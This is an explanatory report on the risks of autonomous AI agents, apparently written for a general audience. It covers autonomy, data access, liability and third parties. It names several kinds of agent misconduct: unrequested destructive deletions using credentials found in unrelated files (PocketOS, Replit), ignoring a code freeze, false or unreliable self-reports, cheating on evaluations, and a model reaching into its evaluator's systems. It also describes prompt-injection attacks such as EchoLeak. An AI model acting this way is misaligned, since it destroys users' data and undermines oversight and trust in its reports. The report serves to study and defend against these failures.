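# Risks of autonomous AI agents: autonomy, liability, data access and third parties

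## What AI agents are and how they create risk

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, step by step, without a person approving each step. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses travel as an example: generative AI plans a trip, while an agent also books it and makes sure that it does not clash with the traveller's other appointments. There is no more precise definition that everyone accepts. The framework for agents that Singapore's government published in January 2026 also describes them in general terms, as planning and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

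When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to read it and act on it. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that this limits the harm a chatbot can do. An agent acts without that person, so its mistakes take effect directly, as sent emails, charged cards and deleted files.

### The loop

Suppose Dana has a meeting in Chicago at 2 p.m. on Thursday, and on Wednesday evening her airline cancels her flight. She uses a travel assistant with access to her email, calendar and payment card. She types that she needs to get there in time and asks it to sort out the hotel.

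1. A program around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, passes Dana's request to the model along with a list of tools: search the mailbox, read the calendar, search flights, pay, send an email.
2. The model produces a line of structured text that names one tool and its inputs, here a mailbox search for the airline's name. Nothing has happened in the world yet.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, the cancellation notice, to the text that the model reads next.
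4. The model reads the notice and calls the calendar, which returns the 2 p.m. meeting and a dinner at seven.
5. A flight search returns several options. The model selects one that lands at eleven and calls the payment tool, and the scaffold charges the card.
6. More rounds follow, in which the agent changes the hotel booking and emails the client about the new arrival time.
7. The model produces a message to Dana instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

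Dana approved nothing between her request and that last message. The scaffold handles reading a calendar and charging a card the same way, as a line of text that names a tool, unless somebody has built in a stop before the payment. Nobody could have written out the whole run beforehand, because each call depends on what the previous one returned, and the same request on another evening might take a different route. Errors also carry forward from one call to the next. If the model reads the meeting time in the wrong time zone, it will book the wrong flight and hotel night.

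Each of these calls needs a connector and a credential. A connector is software that links an agent to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that *Understanding AI Agents* (2025), a guide for lawyers by the law firm ZwillGen, compares to a universal adapter. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. The bank's computers check the credential but not the intention behind its use, so a valid one works equally well for Dana, the agent or a thief.

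### Capability and use in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the task length at which METR would expect the agent to succeed half the time. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can run unattended.

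*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The gains are clearest where a program can check the answer. Models do less well on tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. When METR asked them to do this, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), although newer models have improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task.

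The research group Epoch AI found similar results when it gave agents the work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, the two best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models tested, including the two strongest public models at the time, met Epoch's standard for employees.

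Rebooking a flight is a short task by METR's measure, but it is awkward because it requires judgment, such as deciding how much to pay for a seat, and agents score lower on tasks that require judgment. Unlike a failed attempt in a test, a failed attempt with Dana's card might cost her several hundred dollars.

Companies are already using agents. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 79% of respondents having agents in production, but only 20% of the same respondents said that their organisations used them broadly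 and consistently. "In production" can mean one agent in one department, and Genpact sells AI services, so McKinsey's figures are probably the better guide to serious use. In a survey of 1,667 executives by IBM and Oxford Economics, 48% said that agents act across workflows, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026).

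### Four areas of risk

The first area of risk is autonomy, because an agent may do something that nobody asked for. When Dana said to sort out the hotel, she may have meant that the booking should move by a night, but the agent may instead cancel a non-refundable room and book a more expensive one across town. Computer scientists call this problem an incomplete objective. Nobody can list every constraint in advance, so the model has to fill in the rest. A human assistant would probably have phoned Dana to check, but ZwillGen's lawyers point out that agents may carry out a high-stakes decision with the same confidence as a routine one.

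Agents also create risk through the data they can access. The mailbox that holds the cancellation notice also holds tax returns, doctor's letters and password-reset links. An agent can leak data even without an attacker. ZwillGen describes a hypothetical shopping agent that buys everything on a customer's list and even saves money, but gives her payment details and shopping history to an obscure deal site. An evaluation that measured only whether the agent met its goal would not detect the leak.

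An agent can also harm the other people and companies it deals with, and they can use it to harm its user. The agent may hold two hotel rooms and use only one, leaving the hotel with an empty room. Or an outsider may turn the agent against its user by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. This works because the scaffold adds each tool result to the same text that contains Dana's request, and the model cannot reliably tell her words from a stranger's. If a hotel's web page includes a hidden instruction to forward recent emails to some address, the model may produce a tool call that does so.

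Liability is the last area, and it depends on the other three: when something has gone wrong, who has to pay?

In practice, the four areas overlap. An agent's access determines how much harm a wrong decision can do. If Dana's card has a $400 limit, the payment is declined when the agent tries to buy a $900 seat. If the agent can read her mailbox but cannot send from it, the hidden line on the hotel page can do much less harm. The coding agent that deleted the data of the company PocketOS could not have done so with read-only access, however bad its reasoning.

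That is the case for least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. For Dana, it might mean a card number that stops working on Friday, access to the airline's messages but not the rest of her mailbox, and a short list of sites the agent may contact. ZwillGen recommends similar measures for companies, along with a human check at natural boundaries such as the checkout. But the rule is older than agents and a little harder to apply to them. An engineer can work out what access ordinary software needs because its job is fixed. An agent chooses each step as it works, and much of its appeal is that the user doesn't have to think through which systems it will use.

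Riedl and Desai are fairly relaxed about unintended purchases because online commerce already has safeguards. Sellers require a login and a working card, banks enforce credit limits, and card issuers can often reverse a charge that the customer disputes. This argument is persuasive for Dana's airfare, although reversing the charge may simply move the loss to the airline. But a bank can't reverse an email leak or a database deletion.

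### The chain of parties

Even this small errand involves a good number of companies.

| Party | Who it is | In Dana's case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | An AI laboratory | How the model responds to instructions, including planted ones |
| Deployer | The company that puts the agent to work, in its own business or as a product | The travel-assistant company | Which tools the agent has, its standing instructions, and any stops for approval |
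| User | The person or company for whom the agent acts | Dana | The goal, and which accounts she connects |
| Tool vendors | The companies that supply connectors and services the agent calls | The makers of the mailbox connector, the flight search and the payment service | What each call can do and what it returns |
| Outside parties | Anyone else the agent affects | The airline, the hotel, and the client whose emails sit in Dana's mailbox | Often very little |

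One company can have several of these roles, as when an AI laboratory sells an agent built on its own model. Outside parties can be sizable businesses, such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which had an intrusion involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

The deployer can steer an agent that appears to work only for the user. It writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally never sees and that generally take priority over the user's own. Riedl and Desai imagine a buyer who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The buyer gets the item within her budget and has no way of knowing that she overpaid. A human agent who did the same would have broken a duty of loyalty.

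A longer chain also makes blame harder to assign. If the agent books the hotel for the wrong night, the model may have misread a date, or the connector may have returned it in an unexpected format. The deployer could have asked for confirmation but didn't, and Dana's request was vague. Each company holds only its own part of the evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" in which existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that a system gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used.

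### Authority and liability in law

In the existing law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal's legal responsibility for what the agent does depends largely on the agent's authority, which comes in two main forms.

Actual authority is what the principal has permitted, either expressly or by implication. Implied authority covers whatever the agent can reasonably understand the job to require. Riedl and Desai use the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most $100. She has not named a carrier, so the agent can choose one, and picking a $95 courier over the $75 post would likely count as reasonable. If the agent spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may owe her the extra $50.

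Apparent authority depends on what the outsider sees. If a company gives someone the title of vice president of operations and matching business cards, it may have to honour a large contract they sign, even if it had privately told them not to. Blycha and colleagues, who use the other common name, ostensible authority, say that the principal's words or conduct must have represented that the agent had authority, and that the outsider must reasonably have relied on that.

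Suppose Dana had set a $400 limit and her assistant bought the $900 seat. If the assistant were human, he would have had no actual authority to buy it, but the airline could argue that he had apparent authority because it saw a genuine account and a working card. Dana might well have to pay the airline, and she could then recover the difference from him. The airline could also sue him for any loss he caused by exceeding his authority, and if he had concealed that he was buying for someone else, it could treat the purchase as his own.

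These claims have no defendant when the agent is software. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot agree to the relationship, owns nothing, owes no duty, and cannot be sued. The law can treat a non-human as a person, as it does a company, but a company has assets that a court can reach and directors who may be personally liable. No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person. It is unclear how far courts will apply the rest of agency law by analogy. Riedl and Desai expect it to serve more as a guide than as directly applicable rules. Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which the other side is shown a credential, but they leave unresolved whether that credential could count as the principal's word that the agent had authority.

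So a person or a company has to bear the loss, and which one does depends partly on the standard of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In Dana's case, a court might consider whether a careful deployer would have required approval before a payment of that size. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so the deployer's precautions would be no defence. Product liability holds the manufacturer, and sometimes the seller, responsible for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. It mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would rarely apply to an overpriced airline seat.

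Blycha and colleagues think a deployer accused of negligence should not escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Under the decisions they rely on, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about, and after several published incidents any deployer ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things that cannot be undone. That seems right, but it leaves open how much care is enough. They treat strict liability for deployers as an unresolved question, and warn that it could become an obstacle to using agents at all if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. They propose a legal register of AI agents, which gives them some reason to make the present position look bleak.

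## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a company's data

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one those businesses relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented the storage for the database from Railway, a hosting company.

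Most of the facts come from two people with a stake in the matter. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, gave his account on X the day after the deletion, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account soon afterwards, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and he disagrees with Crane about two of the causes. Some reports have the date wrong. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

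### Nine seconds

Crane describes the following sequence.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that PocketOS used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
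3. It needed a credential to do this. It searched other files and found a Railway token in one that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's servers a single command with the token and the volume's ID. The token was valid, so the servers deleted the volume, which held the production data. The backups that Crane could see in his account went too.

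The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest restorable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

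When Crane published his post, he had been waiting for more than 30 hours, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Cybersecurity News misreported this wait as a 30-hour operational crisis. By the time he posted, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps, and Crane expected the billing records alone to take weeks to sort out.

Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. So apparently little or no data was permanently lost, which many retellings leave out. The harm was a weekend of emergency work and whatever business the rental companies lost, and those companies had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway. Crane contacted lawyers, but the damages he can recover probably depend on the contracts he accepted from the two vendors.

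### Four causes

The agent tried to fix something nobody had asked it to fix. It found a token with far broader permissions than its owner knew about. Railway deleted the data without asking anyone to confirm, and the backups seemed to disappear with it. Would changing just one of these things have kept PocketOS safe?

If the agent had reported the mismatch and stopped, it would not have deleted the data that Friday, but the token would still have been in the file for another agent, a faulty script or a thief to use. A company also can't rule out overstepping by an agent the way it can revoke a token, because no developer can yet guarantee that a model will never overstep. The agent may also have been wrong about what it was deleting, since it wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If that had been correct, PocketOS would have lost only some test data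 from the same unrequested deletion.

Crane says that every Railway token is effectively "root", able to do anything, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or even one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token too much access.

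Abdelwahab and Crane may both be right, because they are talking about different limits. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted in where they work, while Crane also wanted to restrict what a token can do. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed this token to manage its services' domains, presumably including live ones, and a token for the production environment could still have deleted the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the loss. Abdelwahab describes a system with finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that act for a user, not for a token that a developer keeps on a laptop.

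A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent could not complete it by itself. If Railway's servers had required the agent to repeat the volume's name, the agent could have done so. Crane therefore wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message to a person.

A delay is simpler, and Railway already had one. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway held the deletion for 48 hours and let the customer undo it. The older programming interface that the agent used skipped the delay because scripts had always relied on it to act at once. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a two-day delay would almost certainly have saved everything. Railway has since added the delay to that interface as well. This is a good remedy for deletions, but it wouldn't help with an email that an agent has already sent.

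Separate backups would have made the deletion much less serious, though they would not have stopped it. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab does not dispute this, but says that Railway also keeps disaster backups for every customer at another site, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. That explains how the data was recovered, but it also means that for more than a day neither Crane nor, it seems, the staff he was talking to knew whether a usable backup existed. If Crane had been able to find and restore a recent backup himself, the disruption would probably have lasted a few hours instead of a weekend.

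So a token restricted to domains, a delay, or confirmation from a human would each have prevented the data loss on its own, and all three safeguards are older than AI agents. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, made a similar point in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, saying the agent had "guessed wrong with root access" and asking why anyone had given it production credentials.

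The Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. On Crane's account, though, nobody made that decision. The agent was working in staging and got access to production through a token that someone had left in a file. The main difficulty with credentials and coding agents is that an agent that can read a developer's files has, in effect, every permission attached to the passwords and tokens in them, whatever its user intended. Least privilege therefore has to cover the whole machine. Crane's post is harsh on both vendors and rather brief about PocketOS's own part, which included keeping the token where the agent could read it and having no recent copy of the data outside Railway.

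### Why the written rules did not stop it

Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, in addition to Cursor's standing instructions. He points out that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The rules are only part of the text that the model reads. They make some commands less likely, but nothing checks the finished command against them before the scaffold runs it.

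A permission, by contrast, applies regardless of how the model reasoned. Railway's servers check the token after the model has produced the command. If the token does not cover the volume, the deletion fails, even if the model has misread every rule it was given. In this case the check worked as designed, and the servers allowed the deletion because the token covered the volume.

The rule that the agent later quoted was also narrower than many reports suggest. It forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume through Railway is not a git command. A sensible person would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, but a program that enforced the rule word for word would have allowed it. Written rules cover cases their authors did not foresee only if the model applies them to those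 cases.

Instructions still have a large effect. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave harmless tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, it never exceeded those limits. When the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else, the agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs. A clear statement of scope for the specific task may well work better than a general list of prohibitions like the one PocketOS used.

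Results are less encouraging when a model has a strong reason to break the rule. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on a set of hacking exercises. The sternest version, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Instructions against cheating increased it in four of the models. Such instructions are well worth including, but the remaining risk matters a great deal when a single failure can delete a company's database.

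Cursor also advertises controls that operate outside the model, including guardrails that can block a command and a read-only mode for the agent. Crane says Cursor's safeguards failed, but he does not say which of these controls he had switched on, so it is hard to tell whether they malfunctioned or were never in use.

### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. The reply made the story famous, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

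A model has no memory of the computation that produced an earlier command. When someone asks it for a reason, it generates a plausible answer from the text of the session, including the rules, the command and the question. If that text includes a deleted database and an upset user, the answer is very likely to be an apology that goes through the rules one by one, whatever led to the command. A log of the session would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it had "guessed", as it claimed. Futurism also cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

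Tests confirm that models' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and then asked the models about it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. PocketOS's agent admitted to everything, and may have admitted to too much, given what the git rule covered. The wording of the question and the rest of the session can shape a model's answer.

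The commands the agent ran before the deletion and any reasoning it wrote at the time would be better evidence. Crane's post contains the final command and the confession but not the steps between them. Even a full record might not settle the question, since AISI found that models often wrote no reasoning about the action that counted as cheating.

Clearer labels might have helped prevent the deletion if the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, but probably not if it never considered the difference.

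### The Replit deletion

An earlier incident happened in July 2025 at SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, which also supplies the servers that run the finished application. The agent deleted SaaStr's live database, which held more than 1,200 records, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing.

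In both cases, a person had stated a limit in words, but the agent still had access to production data. Both agents also gave their users questionable accounts of what had happened. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

PocketOS's agent had to find a token that nobody had meant it to use, whereas Replit's product connected its agent to the live database during development. Replit's problem was easier to fix because one company controlled both the agent and the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing any code. PocketOS had assembled its system from several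 vendors, so no single company could have made an equivalent change.

Replit's separation of databases and Railway's 48-hour delay have something in common. Neither depends on the model following an instruction.

### How often agents overstep

Studies of this kind of behaviour do not all measure the same thing. An agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without really doing it. For example, an agent asked to make all the tests pass cheats if it deletes the one that fails, even if it was allowed to edit that file. An agent exceeds its delegated authority when it does something its user has not permitted, which can happen while it is working honestly on the task. The PocketOS agent did this. It had no score to inflate and was trying to solve a real problem, but neither Crane nor anyone else had approved the deletion, even though the token technically allowed it.

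The most recent figures on cheating come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its exact rank among the better models means little. An error of that size could not explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

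Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes some cases like PocketOS. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A low score is therefore some reassurance about overstepping as well. But the tracker's headline percentage combines overstepping with the gaming of scores, so a company that mainly fears deletions cannot use it to separate the two.

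Qu, Zhang and colleagues measured overstepping directly and excluded cheating. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks for a folder to be tidied. The folder contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the file. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords. Across about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model inside. OpenHands, which by default asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in, which suggests that the choice of product can matter as much as the choice of model.

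*SNARE*, a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), ran 10,000 harmless tasks on four agents with five models and found overstepping in 19.51% of the tasks. OpenHands, which had done well in the earlier study, had the highest rate when paired with the Chinese model GLM-5, at 57.2%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers' software directed more runs towards the kinds of scenario that had already caused failures and added small pressures to the prompts and files. Still, the study shows that a product can be cautious in one set of tests and not in another. The scaffold again explained more of the variation (56%) than the model did (21%).

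AISI's tests fall somewhere between the two kinds of measurement because AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In 475 runs of each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. The tasks involved hacking, which probably invites rule-breaking more than ordinary office work does. One incident resembles PocketOS in that the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it instead of reporting it. AISI had misconfigured a test so that no legitimate solution existed, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

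All of these figures come from tests on tasks set by researchers. The best evidence on ordinary work comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions. In 1.9% of sessions from a public collection, agents seriously weakened the review of their own work without permission, for example by merging code into the main version of a program without approval. The rate in Transluce's own sessions was 0.0%. At the public rate, a company whose agents ran 500 such sessions a week could expect nine or ten serious cases. The gap suggests that much depends on who uses the agents and how, although the two sets of sessions differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

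Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints from users about agents. The complaints are unverified and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Of these, 17.2% involve destructive actions and only 1.4% involve the misuse of credentials. The credentials figure is probably too low, because users notice a missing database straight away but may never find out that an agent has read and copied a password. In one *SNARE* scenario, which asked only for a database migration, all four agents opened a file of live production credentials and copied them into their output.

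## EchoLeak: outsiders reach private data through an agent

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. By emailing an employee, an outsider could make the assistant send out company data that the employee was entitled to see. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, deleted data by mistake, without any attack, using a token it was never meant to use. EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025, and the standard catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

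Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for its office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open, adds the relevant passages to the text the model reads, and writes an answer. Some of those passages may come from an outsider's email. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, wrote an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for the model. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and write an answer that sent internal data to the attacker's server as soon as it was displayed.

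People called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind, but Aim's researchers got past all three of Copilot's defenses. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes these as a filter for planted instructions, another filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which sites the page could contact.

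The flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The exposed data could include Outlook email, OneDrive and Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim reported the problem privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw, and no customer is known to have lost data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use, though that word is too strong for a proof of concept. But the flaw remained open for about four months after Aim reported it, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

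The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that a dozen other products had already had versions of the same problem.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program that uses its legitimate access for the wrong person a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a company's compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the billing records without checking whether the user had permission to do so.

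Copilot was in a similar position, because it had the employee's access while the stranger supplied the instruction. But Hardy's compiler is easier to fix, because a programmer can make it check whose permission applies to each file. A language model has no equivalent check, because it receives the employee's question and the stranger's email as one text.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent that by sending the program's own command to the database separately from whatever the user typed. Reddy and Gujral point out that this kind of defense doesn't work for ordinary language, which has no fixed format to check against.

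Better credentials would not have solved the problem either, because Copilot had only the employee's own access, whereas the PocketOS token was far too broad for its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly distinguishes access control, which covers what data an agent may see, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts. For example, an employee's permission to read a salary file does not include permission to send a copy to an unknown server.

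### Three conditions

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that users should avoid combining all three. Dana's travel assistant combines them because it can read her mailbox, reads hotel websites and can send email.

The route by which data leaves is often hard to spot. Copilot had no tool for sending email, but displaying its answer was enough to contact an outside server. Willison notes that loading an image or offering the user a link can also carry stolen data. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route. This works less well for someone who connects a mailbox, a browser and a payment service from three different vendors, because no single vendor sees the combination.

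Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in any one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

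| What the agent goes without | How the email assistant would work | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads messages only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it | Answers that draw on the user's own mail and files |
| Freedom to act or communicate | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Speed, and the option of leaving it unattended |

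Each option makes the assistant much less useful. Meta also discusses a travel assistant much like Dana's that would ask for confirmation before any reservation or payment and visit only web addresses from trusted sources. For Dana, confirming might take two taps, which seems reasonable. A company with thousands of bookings a day would need staff to approve them, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

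Meta says that the rule also does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the principle of least privilege. As far as anyone knows, PocketOS's agent read nothing that an attacker had written. It could access and change a sensitive system, but those are only two of the three properties, so it would have satisfied the rule.

Another approach is to separate planning from reading. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A different model, with no access to tools, extracts facts such as a date or a price from the untrusted material. Ordinary software then runs the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before a tool can use it. If Dana's assistant worked this way, a hotel's web page could give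 it a false price but could not add a step that forwards her email.

The drawback is that someone must be able to plan the task before reading anything. Dana's errand nearly meets this condition, since finding the cancellation, checking the calendar and booking a flight are predictable steps. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" can't be planned in advance because the steps depend on what the emails say.

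### How often attacks succeed

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest with $171,800 in prizes, which AISI and several AI laboratories sponsored. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts worked, and all 22 models failed repeatedly on every kind of violation. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for attacks that people typed directly into the chat. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% of all attempts that worked, probably because a session could include several attempts.

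A later Gray Swan contest covered only planted instructions and had a stricter standard for success: in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

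The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models resist these attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from its contests because they had worked on several models. A single attempt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 1.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Gray Swan switched off the prompt injection safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the products may do better. But people wrote the attacks for other models, so the test is easier than facing an attacker who targets Fable 5.1 itself.

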